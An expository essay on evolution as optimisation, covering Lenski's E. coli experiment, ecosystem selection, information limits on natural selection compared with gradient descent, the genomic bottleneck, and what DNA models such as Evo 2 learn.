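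An evolved solution can also become outdated when the environment changes. As soot darkened the trees around Manchester in the nineteenth century, birds found pale peppered moths more easily, and by the end of the century about 98% of the local peppered moths were dark. The pale form returned after Britain passed clean-air laws in the 1950s. The moths could adapt quickly because they have short lives and both colours already existed in the population. A slower-breeding species may still be adapting to one set of conditions when the next arrives.

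More than 99% of the species that have ever lived are extinct, which weakens the argument that living species must hold good solutions because their ancestors all survived. The last members of every extinct species also had an unbroken line of ancestors. Extinct species weren't necessarily badly adapted, since an asteroid can wipe out a species that was doing very well. Selection doesn't favour a variant because it would be useful in a future catastrophe.

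### Bacteria in a constant environment

In 1988 the microbiologist Richard Lenski began an experiment that removes most environmental change. He started twelve populations of *E. coli* from almost identical ancestors, in flasks containing a little glucose. Every day, researchers move 1% of each population to a fresh flask, where the bacteria multiply a hundredfold over six to seven generations, until the glucose runs out. They also freeze samples every 500 generations. Because the frozen bacteria stay alive, a population can compete against its ancestors, which provides the fixed standard of fitness that nature usually lacks.

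After 50,000 generations, a typical population was about 70% fitter than the ancestor, as Lenski (2017), in *What is adaptation by natural selection?*, reports. Fitness here is the ratio of the two growth rates when the strains compete in the same flask. Improvement had slowed a great deal by then, so the bacteria might have been approaching a ceiling. Lenski, Wiser and colleagues (2015), in *Sustained fitness gains and variability in fitness trajectories*, checked this with more than 1,100 further competitions. They compared two curves that earlier work had fitted to the first 50,000 generations:

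*w* = 1 + 0.7007*t* / (*t* + 4431)

*w* = (0.00515*t* + 1)^0.0950

Here *w* is fitness relative to the ancestor and *t* is the number of generations. The upper curve can never pass 1.7, while the lower one keeps rising, but more and more slowly. Between generations 40,000 and 60,000, the upper curve predicted a gain of 1.3% and the lower one predicted 3.9%. All nine populations that the team could test had improved, by 5.1% on average.

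No finite experiment can rule out an eventual limit on fitness, and Lenski and colleagues conclude only that adaptation can continue indefinitely "or at least for a long time". If fitness kept following the lower curve, the bacteria would be twice as fit as their ancestor after about 286,000 generations, which would take roughly 120 years. They have now passed 80,000, according to Barrick Lab's *80,000 Generations*. For humans, 60,000 generations would take about one and a half million years, and no human environment has stayed constant for that long. Bacteria with huge populations hadn't finished adapting to a flask of sugar water in that many generations, so it is hard to believe that large animals have finished adapting to anything as complicated as a forest.

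The room for improvement depends on the conditions. *Antibiotic susceptibility of Escherichia coli is affected by evolutionary history* showed that *E. coli* short of nitrogen became 56% fitter in 1,000 generations. Lenski's bacteria, which were short of carbon, needed at least 20,000 generations for similar gains.

Lenski's flasks had also contained a second possible food, citrate, from the start. It was more plentiful than glucose, but *E. coli* normally can't take it up when oxygen is present. One of the twelve populations began to grow on citrate after about 31,000 generations. None of the other eleven had done so after 66,000, although billions of mutations had occurred in each. Lenski explains that the change required a rearrangement of DNA that switched on the gene for a transporter protein, and that growing efficiently on citrate then took further mutations elsewhere in the genome.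 The other populations kept getting better at using glucose, but the small steps that improved them did not lead to the better option of using citrate as well.

The populations did find similar answers to the glucose problem. In those with normal mutation rates, more than half of the mutations that altered proteins fell in just 2% of the protein-coding genes. But the bacteria also changed the problem, even though the researchers kept the environment constant. In one population, two lineages have lived side by side for more than 40,000 generations because one competes better for glucose and the other is better at using acetate, a waste product that the bacteria release and that wasn't in the original medium. Even early mutations that researchers had considered beneficial in all circumstances have effects that depend on how common they are, according to *Frequency-dependent fitness effects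 are ubiquitous*. In an older yeast experiment by Charlotte Paquin and Julian Adams, which Lenski describes, each new type beat the one before it, yet fitness declined over the long term.

### Why selection rarely acts on ecosystems

Selection can improve ecosystems as wholes only if they leave descendants that resemble them. Forests don't, because their trees, fungi and insects spread separately and at different speeds, and the members of a new forest come from many places. An oak that shades out its neighbours can therefore leave more acorns even if the forest becomes less productive or more likely to burn. *What can ecosystems learn?* (Power, Watson and colleagues, 2015) accordingly treats an ecosystem as a collection of individually adapted species, and not usually as something selection acts on.

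A few natural communities do have something like offspring. Some beetles carry mites, worms and microbes from one short-lived food source to the next. David Sloan Wilson and Elliott Sober argued in 1989 that communities that helped their beetle would spread at the expense of those that harmed it, as *Eco-evolutionary dynamics of nested Darwinian populations and the emergence of community-level heredity* recounts. They also pointed out that people could breed communities in a laboratory, much as farmers breed cattle.

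Swenson, Wilson and Elias (2000), in *Artificial ecosystem selection*, applied artificial selection to whole ecosystems. They grew plants in pots of soil and used soil from the pots with the largest plants to start the next set of pots. In another experiment, they selected small aquatic ecosystems for their acidity. Part of the variation between ecosystems was heritable, even though each began with thousands of species. But Arias-Sánchez, Vessman and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial selection improves pollutant degradation by bacterial communities*, point out that some of the comparison lines in this early work also improved, and that overall the communities didn't perform significantly better than at the start.

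Later trials have had mixed results. Yu, Zhang and Zhang (2023), in *The effectiveness of artificial microbial community selection*, combined 13 experiments that compared selected communities with communities chosen at random. The selected communities did 28% better on average, but the margin of error ran from 7% worse to 76% better. The average advantage fell to 9% without one experiment, whose selected communities ended up breaking down an antifungal drug nine times as well as the random ones. That experiment kept 92 communities in its selection line and never mixed them. Across all 13 experiments, selection worked better with more communities and no mixing, probably because both preserve the differences between communities that selection acts on.

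A trial with fruit flies shows how selection on microbial communities can go wrong. The researchers wanted adult flies to emerge sooner, so they repeatedly passed on the microbes from the growth medium of the fastest-developing third. "Parent" and "offspring" microbes had very similar effects, and the breeders' usual formula, response equals heritability times strength of selection, implied that the flies could emerge more than a day earlier by the end. They did emerge somewhat earlier, but so did flies whose microbes the researchers had passed on at random. The microbes' own evolution had caused the change, as the paper's title, *Effects of microbial evolution dominate those of experimental host-mediated indirect selection*, indicates. Bacteria go through many generations between rounds of community selection, and fast growers take over whether or not they produce the trait the breeder wants.

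Arias-Sánchez and colleagues got around this by taking the communities apart. They assembled 29 communities of four bacterial species each, from a pool of eleven, and grew them on a polluting industrial fluid used to cool and lubricate metal during cutting. After four days they kept the ten communities that had broken down the most pollutant, separated their species on plates and built 29 new communities similar to those ten, most of them with one species swapped. After 18 rounds, the five best communities broke down 73% of the pollutant, compared with 62% for the best five at the start and 63% in a line where the researchers selected communities at random.

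This is a success for selection among communities, but the researchers supplied the heredity themselves by restoring equal numbers of each species every week. Most of the species hardly changed, and the procedure was mainly a search through combinations of them. The design allowed only 174 combinations, so the team could have tested them all, and it tried 167, including those in the random line. Natural ecosystems contain far more species, and nobody restores equal numbers of each after every round.

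### Ecosystems that store their past

Even without selection among ecosystems, an ecosystem may become organised in ways that reflect its history. Power and colleagues modelled 400 competing species. Mutations that reduce the harm species *i* suffers from species *j* arise more often if *i* is abundant, and they help more if *j* is abundant. Competition between the two therefore eases at a rate of

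*vᵢⱼ* = *r* × *xᵢ* × *xⱼ*

where the *x* terms are the species' abundances and *r* depends on mutation and growth. Two species that both have an abundance of 10 adjust to each other 25 times as fast as two with an abundance of 2. The model keeps the total competition that each species faces constant, so a species that gets along better with one neighbour must compete harder with others. The equation has the same form as Hebb's rule, a classic learning rule for neural networks that strengthens the connection between two neurons when both are active together.

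Power and colleagues alternated the model between two climates, each favouring a different set of species. Eventually the community would settle into one of those two sets from any starting point, even when the climate no longer favoured either. If only a few members of a set were present, the rest grew back. A community that started as a blend of 55% of one set and 45% of the other settled into the first. A Hopfield network, a simple neural network that stores patterns, restores a damaged picture in the same way.

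A memory isn't necessarily a solution, though. Hebb's rule is a form of unsupervised learning: it reinforces whatever occurs often, with no reward or error signal to show whether the result was good. In another run, a community that had evolved in one climate kept its old composition after the climate changed. This made it resilient but less responsive to current conditions. If a real lake had alternated between clear water and algal blooms in the past, this kind of learning would make it good at returning to either state.

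The memory results also depend on simplifications. In the simulations, any two species affect each other equally strongly. The paper's reviewers, Ricard Solé and Rob Knight, objected that real interactions are often lopsided, and Solé added that populations may then fluctuate chaotically instead of settling. Power and colleagues correctly replied that their derivation of the learning rule doesn't need this symmetry, but the memory simulations used it. The memory also broke down in very long runs, because the evolved interactions grew so strong that a change of climate could no longer move the community out of its current state.

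*Natural Induction* develops the idea further, using a physical model of a network whose connections slowly give way under strain. When disturbed repeatedly, the network gets better at finding arrangements that relieve the strain, without any variation or selection. If something similar happens in ecosystems, they could solve a kind of problem after all, but they would be reducing strain within the network, which need not benefit its members or achieve anything people want.

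### Evolution as autoencoding

In *Evolution is driven by natural autoencoding* (2023), the immunologist Irun Cohen and the computer scientist Assaf Marron make the much larger claim that the living world works somewhat like an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses its input into a short code and then reconstructs the input from the code. An autoencoder might reduce a million-pixel picture of a straight line to the line's two ends, its width and its colour. Training minimises the difference between the original and the reconstruction. In their account, interactions that can repeat, such as bees visiting flowers, leave lasting traces in genes, bodies and surroundings, which together make up a species' "interaction code". The code then produces the interactions again, and interactions that can't repeat disappear. Cohen and Marron call the result "survival of the fitted", as opposed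 to survival of the fittest.

The proposal is right that much of what a species does depends on more than its DNA. Bees have no gene for honey, for example, and making it takes enzymes, flowers and suitable weather. The proposal is less convincing as a replacement for natural selection. If some interactions persist because they keep reproducing themselves, that is very close to selection, and Cohen and Marron give no equation or measurement that would distinguish the two. They also argue that sexual reproduction is necessary because shuffling genes creates disorder, which offsets the order in a new organism. But organisms offset their order by giving off heat, and bacteria do this without sex.

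According to the proposal itself, natural autoencoding has no goal and no loss function, and this difference matters most for whether ecosystems are solved problems. *The biosphere computes evolution by autoencoding interacting organisms into species* (Cohen and Marron, 2022), an earlier version of the proposal, explains that interactions persist because they happen to work, not because they score well on some external criterion. An engineer can check how accurately an autoencoder reconstructs a picture, but the biosphere has no corresponding measure, so nobody can say how good its codes are or whether better ones exist. Even if the theory were correct, it therefore wouldn't make ecosystems solved optimisation problems.

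### Solutions to which problem?

It makes sense to call a trait a solution when biologists can name the problem, the available alternatives and the conditions under which the trait outperforms those alternatives. Triosephosphate isomerase passes this test for the watery inside of a cell. A chemist who wants the same reaction in an industrial solvent has a different problem, and the enzyme may fall apart in that solvent. The length of time a male dung fly spends mating is a good solution for a male at a cowpat with a certain number of rivals.

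A species combines traits of very uneven quality, and a long evolutionary history doesn't guarantee that little is left to improve. The *E. coli* that Lenski put into flasks in 1988 came from a lineage billions of years old, yet its descendants still improved by 70% in this new environment.

In ecosystems, the best candidates for solutions are relationships in which selection has acted on both partners, such as the one between clover and the bacteria that supply it with nitrogen. A wetland that cleans a town's water didn't replace other wetlands by cleaning water better. An engineer can learn from how it works without assuming that its mix of species is the best one for the job. When Arias-Sánchez and colleagues grew all eleven of their species together on the pollutant, the full set broke down less of it than some of the species did alone.

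## How much information has selection stored, and how does gradient descent compare?

The human genome has about 3 billion bases, the letters of DNA. There are four kinds of base, so each position can record 2 bits, and the whole genome can hold at most 6 billion bits, or 750 megabytes. Selection may have stored less than that, because random sequence takes up as much space as sequence shaped by selection. Anyone who wants to learn from evolution needs to know how much of the genome's sequence is there because of selection.

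### Measuring the effect of selection

Hledík and colleagues measure this with the divergence that appears in free fitness, comparing the probabilities of outcomes with and without selection. If a species evolved again under identical conditions, positions that don't affect fitness would often end up with different letters, while a position where only one letter works would have the same letter again. If selection determines *n* letters in this way, it has accumulated 2*n* bits, however long the rest of the genome is. A weaker preference adds less information. For example, a position holds about 0.16 bits if selection raises the probability of the better of two letters from 50% to 73%.

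The same measure can be applied to a whole population, to the genotype of a randomly chosen individual and to that individual's phenotype. The phenotype can't contain more of this information than the genotype, which can't contain more than the population. A limit on the information in the population therefore limits how precisely selection can shape bodies and behaviour.

Nobody knows how much information selection has stored in the genome of any real organism. Less than 15% of the human genome shows detectable selection, and that part would hold at most 900 million bits, or about 110 megabytes, if every position held the full 2 bits. Hledík and colleagues expect those positions to hold less, because several different sequences can often do the same job. But they point out that the rest of the genome could hold a considerable amount if selection biases a very large number of positions too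 slightly to detect.

### A ceiling on each generation

Hledík and colleagues prove that, on average,

information gained per generation ≤ *k* × *N* × *C*

Here *N* is the size of the population, and *k* is 1 for asexual reproduction and 2 for sexual reproduction, where selection can act on the choice of both parents. *C* is the average "cost of selection". In a population where genotype *g* has a share *x_g* and a fitness *w_g*, relative to the population's average, the cost is

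*C* = Σ *x_g* *w_g* log₂ *w_g*

*C* is zero when all animals are equally fit, and it grows as fitness becomes more unequal. It has a maximum because an animal can produce only so many offspring.

The formula comes from treating the next generation as filled by drawing parents one at a time. The chance of drawing genotype *g* is *x_g* without selection and *x_g* × *w_g* with it. *C* is the divergence between these two probability distributions for a single draw, and a generation takes *kN* draws. Selection can therefore make the next generation diverge by at most *kN* × *C* bits from what chance alone would have produced. A population's final information can't exceed its initial information plus the sum of these divergences over all generations.

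For example, a sexual population of 10,000 might have a variance in relative fitness of 0.01, meaning that an individual's expected number of offspring typically differs from the average by about 10%. When selection is weak, *C* is approximately the variance divided by 2 ln 2, or 0.0072 here. The ceiling is then 2 × 10,000 × 0.0072, or about 144 bits per generation.

This is the most that the population could gain, and a real population might gain nothing. Mutations keep damaging what selection has achieved, so some selection goes into repair. Even a population that has stopped improving needs this repair in every generation, and it adds no information. Changes in the environment can also reverse earlier gains. Hledík and colleagues calculate that, with a cost of 0.03 and a population of 10,000, the bound would let selection specify a tenth of the human genome in a million generations, or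 600 bits per generation. They add that this is unlikely to have happened.

### Why weak selection is efficient

How close a population comes to the ceiling depends largely on how strongly selection acts on each gene. Suppose one individual in an asexual population of 1,024 carries a new variant. Without selection, the variant has a 1 in 1,024 chance of spreading to the whole population. Under the strongest possible selection, only the carrier would reproduce, and the variant would take over in a single generation. This would produce 10 bits of information, since log₂ 1,024 is 10. The cost, *C*, would also be 10, so the ceiling for that generation would be 10,240 bits, and the population would have reached less than a thousandth of it.

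Almost all of the selection in this case goes into making the variant take over quickly. A takeover in one generation would be extremely unlikely by chance, but the final information depends only on where the population ends up, not on how it got there. Under very weak selection, the variant drifts up and down in frequency much as it would have anyway, with slightly better odds of taking over. Hledík and colleagues show that a population can then accumulate up to *N* bits per unit of selection, compared with about one bit under the strongest selection.

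Weak selection on a single gene achieves very little, so the efficiency matters only when selection acts on many genes at once. Hledík and colleagues simulated a population of 40 with 1,000 genes, each with two variants, the better of which raised fitness by 1%. Mating shuffled the genes freely. Selection maintained 88 bits of information in the population despite continual mutation. That is 0.088 bits per gene, which corresponds to an individual having the better variant about 67% of the time, instead of the 50% expected by chance. Selection might be hard to notice at any one gene, but an individual would almost never have the better variant of 670 genes by chance.

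In a larger version with 10,000 genes, populations that reproduced without this shuffling maintained less information at any given cost. Extremely strong selection also did worse than moderate selection, because it removed useful variants of other genes along with the harmful ones.

### One bit or thousands?

Earlier researchers had arrived at much lower limits. In *Natural selection as the process of accumulating genetic information in adaptive evolution* (1961), the geneticist Motoo Kimura defined genetic information by how improbable a genome would be by chance, and showed that it accumulates in proportion to the fitness a population loses while a better gene variant replaces an older one. He estimated that the ancestors of today's higher animals had gained about 100 million bits in the 500 million years since the start of the Cambrian period, or a fifth of a bit per year.

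*A Speed Limit for Evolution* (Worden, 2022) restates a limit from a 1995 paper on how much information a species can gain through selection. The limit is log₂(*n*/2) bits per generation, where *n* is the average number of offspring per couple. If couples average four offspring, of whom two survive to breed, the species can gain at most 1 bit per generation. If they average sixteen, it can gain at most 3. Worden counts only information that shows in an organism's traits. For example, if half of a species has blue eyes and half has brown, and blue eyes then replace brown entirely, the species has gained 1 bit.

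The physicist David MacKay reached a very different answer in 1999. In his model, a genome is a string of *G* positions, each good or bad, and fitness is the number of good ones. The population doubles in every generation and the fitter half survives. If mating shuffles the genes, the population gains on the order of √*G* bits per generation, compared with at most about 1 bit without shuffling. For example, if *G* is 10,000 and the genomes start out random, fitness averages 5,000 with a standard deviation of 50, and keeping the top half raises the average by about 40. Mating then mixes the survivors' genes and restores most of the spread, so the next round of selection can raise the average by nearly as much. With 100 million positions, the gain would be thousands of bits per generation.

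Worden replies that fitness doesn't add up in this way. Every enzyme has to work in a chain of chemical reactions such as the Krebs cycle, which helps cells get energy from food. Extra good letters in one gene can't make up for a broken enzyme elsewhere. Worden imagines a new sense organ that takes 40 bits to specify and makes its owner 20% fitter. It evolves in ten stages, each adding 4 bits and 2% fitness. At each stage, one individual in sixteen has the right 4 bits by chance, and with a 2% advantage this type needs about 130 generations to make up half the population. The ten stages take about 1,300 generations, or 0.03 bits per generation. Worden argues that sex can't make a 2% advantage spread any faster.

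That is right about a single advantage, but the total is slow only if each stage starts after the previous one has finished. If the ten improvements were independent, they could all spread during the same 130 generations, and mating would bring them together in the same individuals. Worden's account suits an eye or a new protein, whose parts have to fit each other, while MacKay's is closer for a trait like body size, to which many gene variants each contribute a little. Effects that multiply are not a problem in themselves, because they add up on a logarithmic scale, and the gene effects in the simulation by Hledík and colleagues did multiply.

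According to Hledík and colleagues, Kimura and Worden found such strict limits because their models left out chance and so behave like the case of strongest selection, where a unit of cost yields about one bit. The newer bound is higher by a factor of *N*, and it doesn't assume that the effects of genes add up. Worden's objection therefore doesn't lower the bound, though it is a reason to doubt that real populations come near it.

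### A handful of bits

This old dispute has become part of an argument about AI. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares warn that superhuman AI could cause human extinction. In *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species* (2025), an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they write that selection acting on human ancestors could learn only "a handful" of bits per generation and had to fit everything into a 750-megabyte genome. Gradient descent adjusts billions or trillions of parameters for every batch of training text. They conclude that it can learn much more from a thousand batches than selection puts into genes in a thousand generations.

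Yudkowsky and Soares cite only a 1966 book by the biologist G. C. Williams for the "mathematical bounds" on selection. According to the forum article *Speed Limit and Complexity Bound For Evolution (post summary)*, Williams argued that most species reached a limit on their total complexity long ago, so there is no reason to think mammals are more complex than dinosaurs were. Such a limit doesn't determine how many bits a population can gain in one generation.

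In an earlier essay, *Natural Selection's Speed Limit and Complexity Bound*, Yudkowsky had calculated that mammals gain at most about 1 bit of information per generation and that the meaningful part of the human genome is at most 25 megabytes. Yudkowsky reasoned that each harmful mutation causes one death on average, because a milder one spreads to more individuals before it kills anybody. With one copying error per 100 million letters and 1 bit of selection, a species could then maintain only about 100 million letters, or 25 megabytes. But Yudkowsky's own simulation didn't match the calculation. The programmer Wei Dai rewrote the simulation and found that the amount of information a population could support grew with the inverse square of the mutation rate, which would allow the whole genome to be meaningful. Yudkowsky withdrew the calculation but kept the impression that species gain roughly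 one bit per generation, since nobody sees them gaining thousands.

Dai's result fits the later theory. Hledík and colleagues find that, under weak selection, the information a population can maintain per unit of cost is about

*N* / (*μ* (1 + 4*Nμ*))

where *μ* is the mutation rate per position. In very large populations this comes close to 1/(4*μ*²), an inverse square. With a population of 10,000 and a mutation rate of one in 100 million, it gives about a trillion bits per unit of cost, far more than the genome can hold. Real genomes fall short of this ideal, partly because neighbouring genes don't shuffle freely and some selection is strong. Still, copying errors alone don't force the meaningful part of the genome down to 25 megabytes.

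"A handful of bits" is wrong as a mathematical limit on a single generation, since a modest amount of variation in fitness already allows 144. But it may well be about right as a long-run average. Worden estimates that animals have gone through about 100 million generations since the Cambrian. If selection had added 900 million bits to the human genome in that time, starting from zero, the average would be 9 bits per generation. Even filling the genome to capacity would take an average of only 60. Selection may have added more in some generations, but these averages exclude any information that was later lost.

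A model trained by gradient descent can't get more information out of a batch than the batch contains beyond what the model could already predict. The loss measures this amount, so a DNA model with a loss of 1.9 bits per letter can learn at most 1.9 million bits from a batch of a million letters, even if the update adjusts a billion parameters. Much of that information will be noise, such as letters that are there because of drift, and memorising them would not help the model predict new sequences.

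A thousand such batches would have a ceiling of 1.9 billion bits, against 144,000 bits for a thousand generations of the population of 10,000. Both numbers are upper limits, so the model and the population could learn less. But the gap is wide enough that Yudkowsky and Soares are probably right about animals like human ancestors, even though the number of parameters isn't a good reason for their claim. The comparison is less straightforward for microbes. For a billion bacteria with the same variance in fitness, the ceiling is about 7 million bits per generation, more than the batch can provide. By MacKay's analysis, though, bacteria that don't exchange genes would gain only about 1 bit per generation, so the actual rate can be far below the ceiling.

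The argument is strongest on the kind of signal each process uses. An animal's whole life produces a single number of offspring, and that number doesn't show which of its gene variants helped. Selection can separate good variants from bad only because each appears in many different bodies over many generations. Gradient descent, by contrast, computes a separate correction for each parameter from a single batch.

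Llama 3.1 405B, a language model that Yudkowsky and Soares use as an example, has 405 billion parameters. At two bytes each, they take up 810 gigabytes, more than a thousand times the capacity of the human genome. But Yudkowsky and Soares also think selection can sometimes find deeper tricks, because it can change how genes build an organism, while gradient descent only adjusts the parameters of a fixed design.

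### The genomic bottleneck

A genome's small capacity matters most for the brain, a problem the neuroscientist Anthony Zador calls the "genomic bottleneck". A human brain has about 100 billion neurons, each with at least a thousand connections. Naming the target of one connection takes about 37 bits, because log₂ of 100 billion is roughly 37. Zador (2019) calculates in *A critique of pure learning* that a full list of the connections would take 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits. That is about 600,000 times the human genome's entire capacity.

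The worm *Caenorhabditis elegans* has 302 neurons, so a table showing which neurons connect to which needs only about 90,000 bits, and its genome can hold about 200 million. Its wiring is largely the same in every worm of an inbred strain. A mammal's genome is too small to hold such a table for its brain, so it has to encode rules for growing the brain instead. A rule such as "connect to your four nearest neighbours" can wire a grid of any size, but a brain wired that way would have very limited abilities.

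Yet animals are born with abilities that look too elaborate for simple rules. A colt can walk within hours, and spiders are born ready to hunt. Different species of deer mice dig differently shaped burrows, and Zador points out that mice raised by foster mothers of another species still dig like their biological parents. He concludes that much of animal behaviour comes from evolution and the rest relies on learning mechanisms that evolution prepared. On this view, evolution is an outer loop, in which the number of offspring serves as a reward, and learning during a lifetime is an inner loop.

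*Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck* (Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues, 2024), from Zador's group, tested whether a small set of rules could produce a network that works without further training. The researchers gave each artificial neuron a short label of ones and zeros. A small "genomic" network used these labels to calculate the connection strength between each pair of neurons, generating a much larger network. They trained the large network briefly on its task, adjusted the small one to reproduce the improved connections, generated the large one again, and repeated the cycle hundreds of times.

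For recognising handwritten digits, the large network had 636,010 parameters and the genomic network that generated it had 1,973, or 322 times fewer. The large network got 94% of new digits right as soon as it was generated. When it started from random parameters instead, ordinary training raised its score from 10% to 98%. With 1,038-fold compression, the generated network still got 79% right. On colour photographs of ten kinds of object, a network generated with 92-fold compression got 76% right, compared with 89% after full training. In the video game BeamRider, a network compressed about 3,500-fold played almost as well from its first game as a trained network.

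Shuvaev and colleagues also expected the bottleneck to keep the most general features of a solution and discard the accidental ones. The evidence for this is mixed. Simulated cheetahs that started with random networks often learned to move forward by tumbling or sliding on their backs, which earned as much reward as running. Cheetahs that started with compressed networks ran normally, and they adapted faster than cheetahs with uncompressed networks when the researchers increased gravity by half. But a network compressed for recognising digits learned to recognise clothing more slowly than one that started at random. In the photograph task, compressed networks performed better at first but then improved no faster than others would have from the same level.

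Other work supports the finding that compression can cause little loss of performance. In *Distilling a Modular Reservoir Through a Genomic Bottleneck* (2026), a simple generative network produced recurrent networks, which feed their activity back into themselves. These performed as well as directly trained networks on two tasks, although their connections were much more compressible. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) describes a version in which the genomic network gives a range of likely strengths for each connection and then samples from it. This is closer to how a mammal's brain develops, because a mammal's genome can't specify each connection exactly.

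These experiments show that a short code can be enough, but they don't show that natural selection could find one. Shuvaev and colleagues used gradient descent for both loops, and their genomic network learned directly from connections that the large network had acquired by training, whereas animals can't encode what they learn in their genes. The results also complicate the comparison of storage, because if fewer than 2,000 parameters can replace 636,010 with only a small loss of accuracy, the size of a neural network greatly overstates how much information it needs for its task, just as the length of a genome overstates how much information selection has stored in it.

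Yudkowsky and Soares use the bottleneck to explain why selection produced real friendship in humans instead of a detailed guide to faking it, though that outcome also depends on how values develop. A more immediate difficulty for training an AI on genomes is that a file of DNA letters doesn't include the living cell and developing body that a genome needs to turn its rules into a brain. Similarly, the 1,973 numbers in the digit experiment produce a working network only with the neurons' labels and the program that turns labels into connections.

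## What do models trained on DNA and proteins learn from evolution?

A DNA sequence records which letters have survived, although it leaves out the cell and body that use it. Brian Hie, one of the leaders of the Evo 2 project, compares this record with the text used to train chatbots. In Arc Institute's *AI can now model and design the genetic code* (2025), he says that just as the world left its imprint on the language of the internet, "evolution has left its imprint on biological sequences". The Arc Institute, a nonprofit research organisation in California, built Evo 2 with the chipmaker NVIDIA and several universities.

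### How survival becomes a training signal

A mutation that breaks something an organism needs usually dies out, so the genomes that biologists collect contain few badly damaging mutations. A network trained to predict these genomes lowers its loss by giving such mutations low probabilities. The training data don't label harmful mutations, so the network has to learn about them from their rarity.

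Once the network is trained, researchers can score a mutation by comparing two of its predictions:

score = ln [*P*(mutant) / *P*(natural)]

For example, cells read genes in groups of three letters called codons. Each codon either specifies an amino acid, one of the building blocks of proteins, or tells the cell to stop building the protein. TAC and TAT both specify the amino acid tyrosine, while TAA and TAG both mean "stop". Suppose a gene contains TAC, and a model gives these invented probabilities to the four possible letters in the third place:

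| Letter | Codon | Meaning | Probability | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C (natural) | TAC | tyrosine | 0.600 | 0 |
| T | TAT | tyrosine | 0.394 | −0.4 |
| A | TAA | stop | 0.003 | −5.3 |
| G | TAG | stop | 0.003 | −5.3 |

The model gives A a probability 200 times lower than C because A would cut the protein short, and organisms whose proteins ended at this point rarely left descendants. T is nearly as likely as C because it leaves the protein unchanged.

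Evo 2 predicts each letter from the letters before it, so a mutation also affects the predictions for the letters after it. Researchers therefore compare the probability of the whole mutant sequence with that of the original. If the A in this example also lowered the probability of each of the next ten letters from 0.6 to 0.5, the score would drop from −5.3 to −7.1. *Foundation-model-guided radiogenomic discovery linking cancer genomes to cancer scans* (2026) uses the size of this difference to estimate how badly mutations in tumours disrupt genes, with 4,096 letters of context on each side of the mutation.

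Protein models work in much the same way, with twenty amino acids in place of DNA's four letters. They can't score a mutation that leaves the protein unchanged, whereas a DNA model can score a change anywhere in the genome. A low score from either kind of model suggests that a mutation is harmful but doesn't prove it, since shared ancestry and uneven mutation rates can also make a letter or amino acid rare.

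### What Evo 2 predicts without labels

*Genome modelling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2* (2026), published in *Nature*, describes a model trained on 9 trillion letters of DNA from all domains of life. The domains are bacteria, archaea (another group of single-celled organisms) and eukaryotes, which include animals, plants and fungi. Evo 2 can take in a million letters at once, and its largest version has 40 billion parameters.

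The team couldn't simply train the model on every genome it had. In the 2025 preprint of the same paper, Brixi, Durrant and colleagues report that training on raw eukaryotic genomes, most of which lie outside genes, gave poor results. They started instead with stretches in and around genes, and brought in longer stretches of whole genomes later. They also reduced the weight of repetitive DNA in the loss:

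*L* = (1/*Z*) Σ *wₜ* ℓ*ₜ*

Here ℓ*ₜ* is the usual loss on letter *t*, *wₜ* is 0.1 in repetitive DNA and 1 elsewhere, and *Z* is the sum of the weights. "Without labels" therefore means that nobody marked mutations as harmful or harmless, but biologists' knowledge of gene locations still shaped the training data.

To test what Evo 2 had learned, Brixi and colleagues changed single letters around the beginnings of thousands of genes. The likelihood fell sharply when they altered the codon that marks where a protein starts. Further into the gene, it fell less for the third letter of each codon than for the first two, as in the tyrosine example. Across 20 species of bacteria and archaea and 16 eukaryotes, mutations that cut a protein short lowered the likelihood far more than mutations that left the protein unchanged. The model's predictions also reflected the different genetic codes that some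 species use. In certain ciliates, a group of single-celled eukaryotes, TGA is the only stop codon, and Evo 2 needed 4,000 to 8,000 letters of surrounding DNA to recognise this.

The harder test was whether these scores could identify mutations that cause disease in people, using ClinVar, a public database of human variants that laboratories have classified as harmful or harmless. For single-letter changes within the protein-coding regions of genes, Evo 2 came fourth, behind the protein models AlphaMissense and ESM-1b and a model called GPN-MSA that compares aligned genomes. It did better than the other models on insertions and deletions within coding regions and on changes outside them. The training data included only one human genome, so Evo 2 can't have learned how common each variant is among people and must have relied mainly on comparisons between species.

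ClinVar mostly covers well-studied variants, so Brixi and colleagues also tested Evo 2 against a laboratory experiment that had measured the effects of 3,893 variants of BRCA1, a gene that raises the risk of breast cancer when damaged. Evo 2's scores separated the variants that disabled the gene from the rest better than any other model's did when the team combined variants inside and outside the protein-coding parts.

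Researchers often report such results as an AUROC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen harmful variant gets a worse score than a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect sorting gives 1. Arc Institute's *Evo 2* (2026) describes a study in which Jiang and colleagues tested the model on domesticated animals and found an AUROC of 0.921. When they compared only variants of the same type, the AUROC fell to 0.844. Some of the model's success therefore came from giving worse scores to types of mutation that are usually more harmful, such as a new stop codon.

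Labels improve the results further. Brixi and colleagues trained a small classifier on Evo 2's internal activity, using some of the BRCA1 variants as labelled examples, and it reached an AUROC of 0.95 on single-letter variants it hadn't been trained on. Goodfire's *Evee explaining genetic variants* reports 0.997 for a similar classifier on 839,000 ClinVar variants. The internal activity therefore contains useful information that the likelihood alone doesn't reveal. But the labels also add information that evolution didn't supply, because they record doctors' and laboratories' judgements about which changes count as harmful.

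The likelihood can also reflect the mix of letters in a sequence rather than its biological function. *The Mechanistic Invariance Test* (2026) examined how DNA models score the short sequences that switch genes on, which work only if their parts are in the right places. In the smallest version of Evo 2, with a billion parameters, the likelihood rose with the share of A and T letters, with a correlation of 0.96. The model also scored sequences higher when one of the parts was in the wrong place. The paper concludes that large-scale training amplifies this bias, but a result from the smallest Evo 2 model cannot establish that. The result does show that a model can do well on average while failing to capture a rule that matters to the cell.

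### What the model represents internally

Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models, helped the Evo 2 team look for biological concepts inside the model. *Interpreting Evo 2* describes how they used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks the model's internal activity into many "features", only a few of which are active at a time. They trained it on the activity in layer 26 as the model processed a billion letters of DNA.

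Some features matched things biologists had already named. Eukaryotic genes consist of exons, which remain in the final message for making a protein, and introns, which the cell cuts out. One feature was active in introns, another at the first letters of an exon, and another at an exon's last letter. Others matched places where proteins attach to DNA to control a gene, or the spirals and sheets that protein chains fold into. Brixi and colleagues also applied the exon and intron features to part of the woolly mammoth's genome, which wasn't in the training data, and the features picked out its exons and introns.

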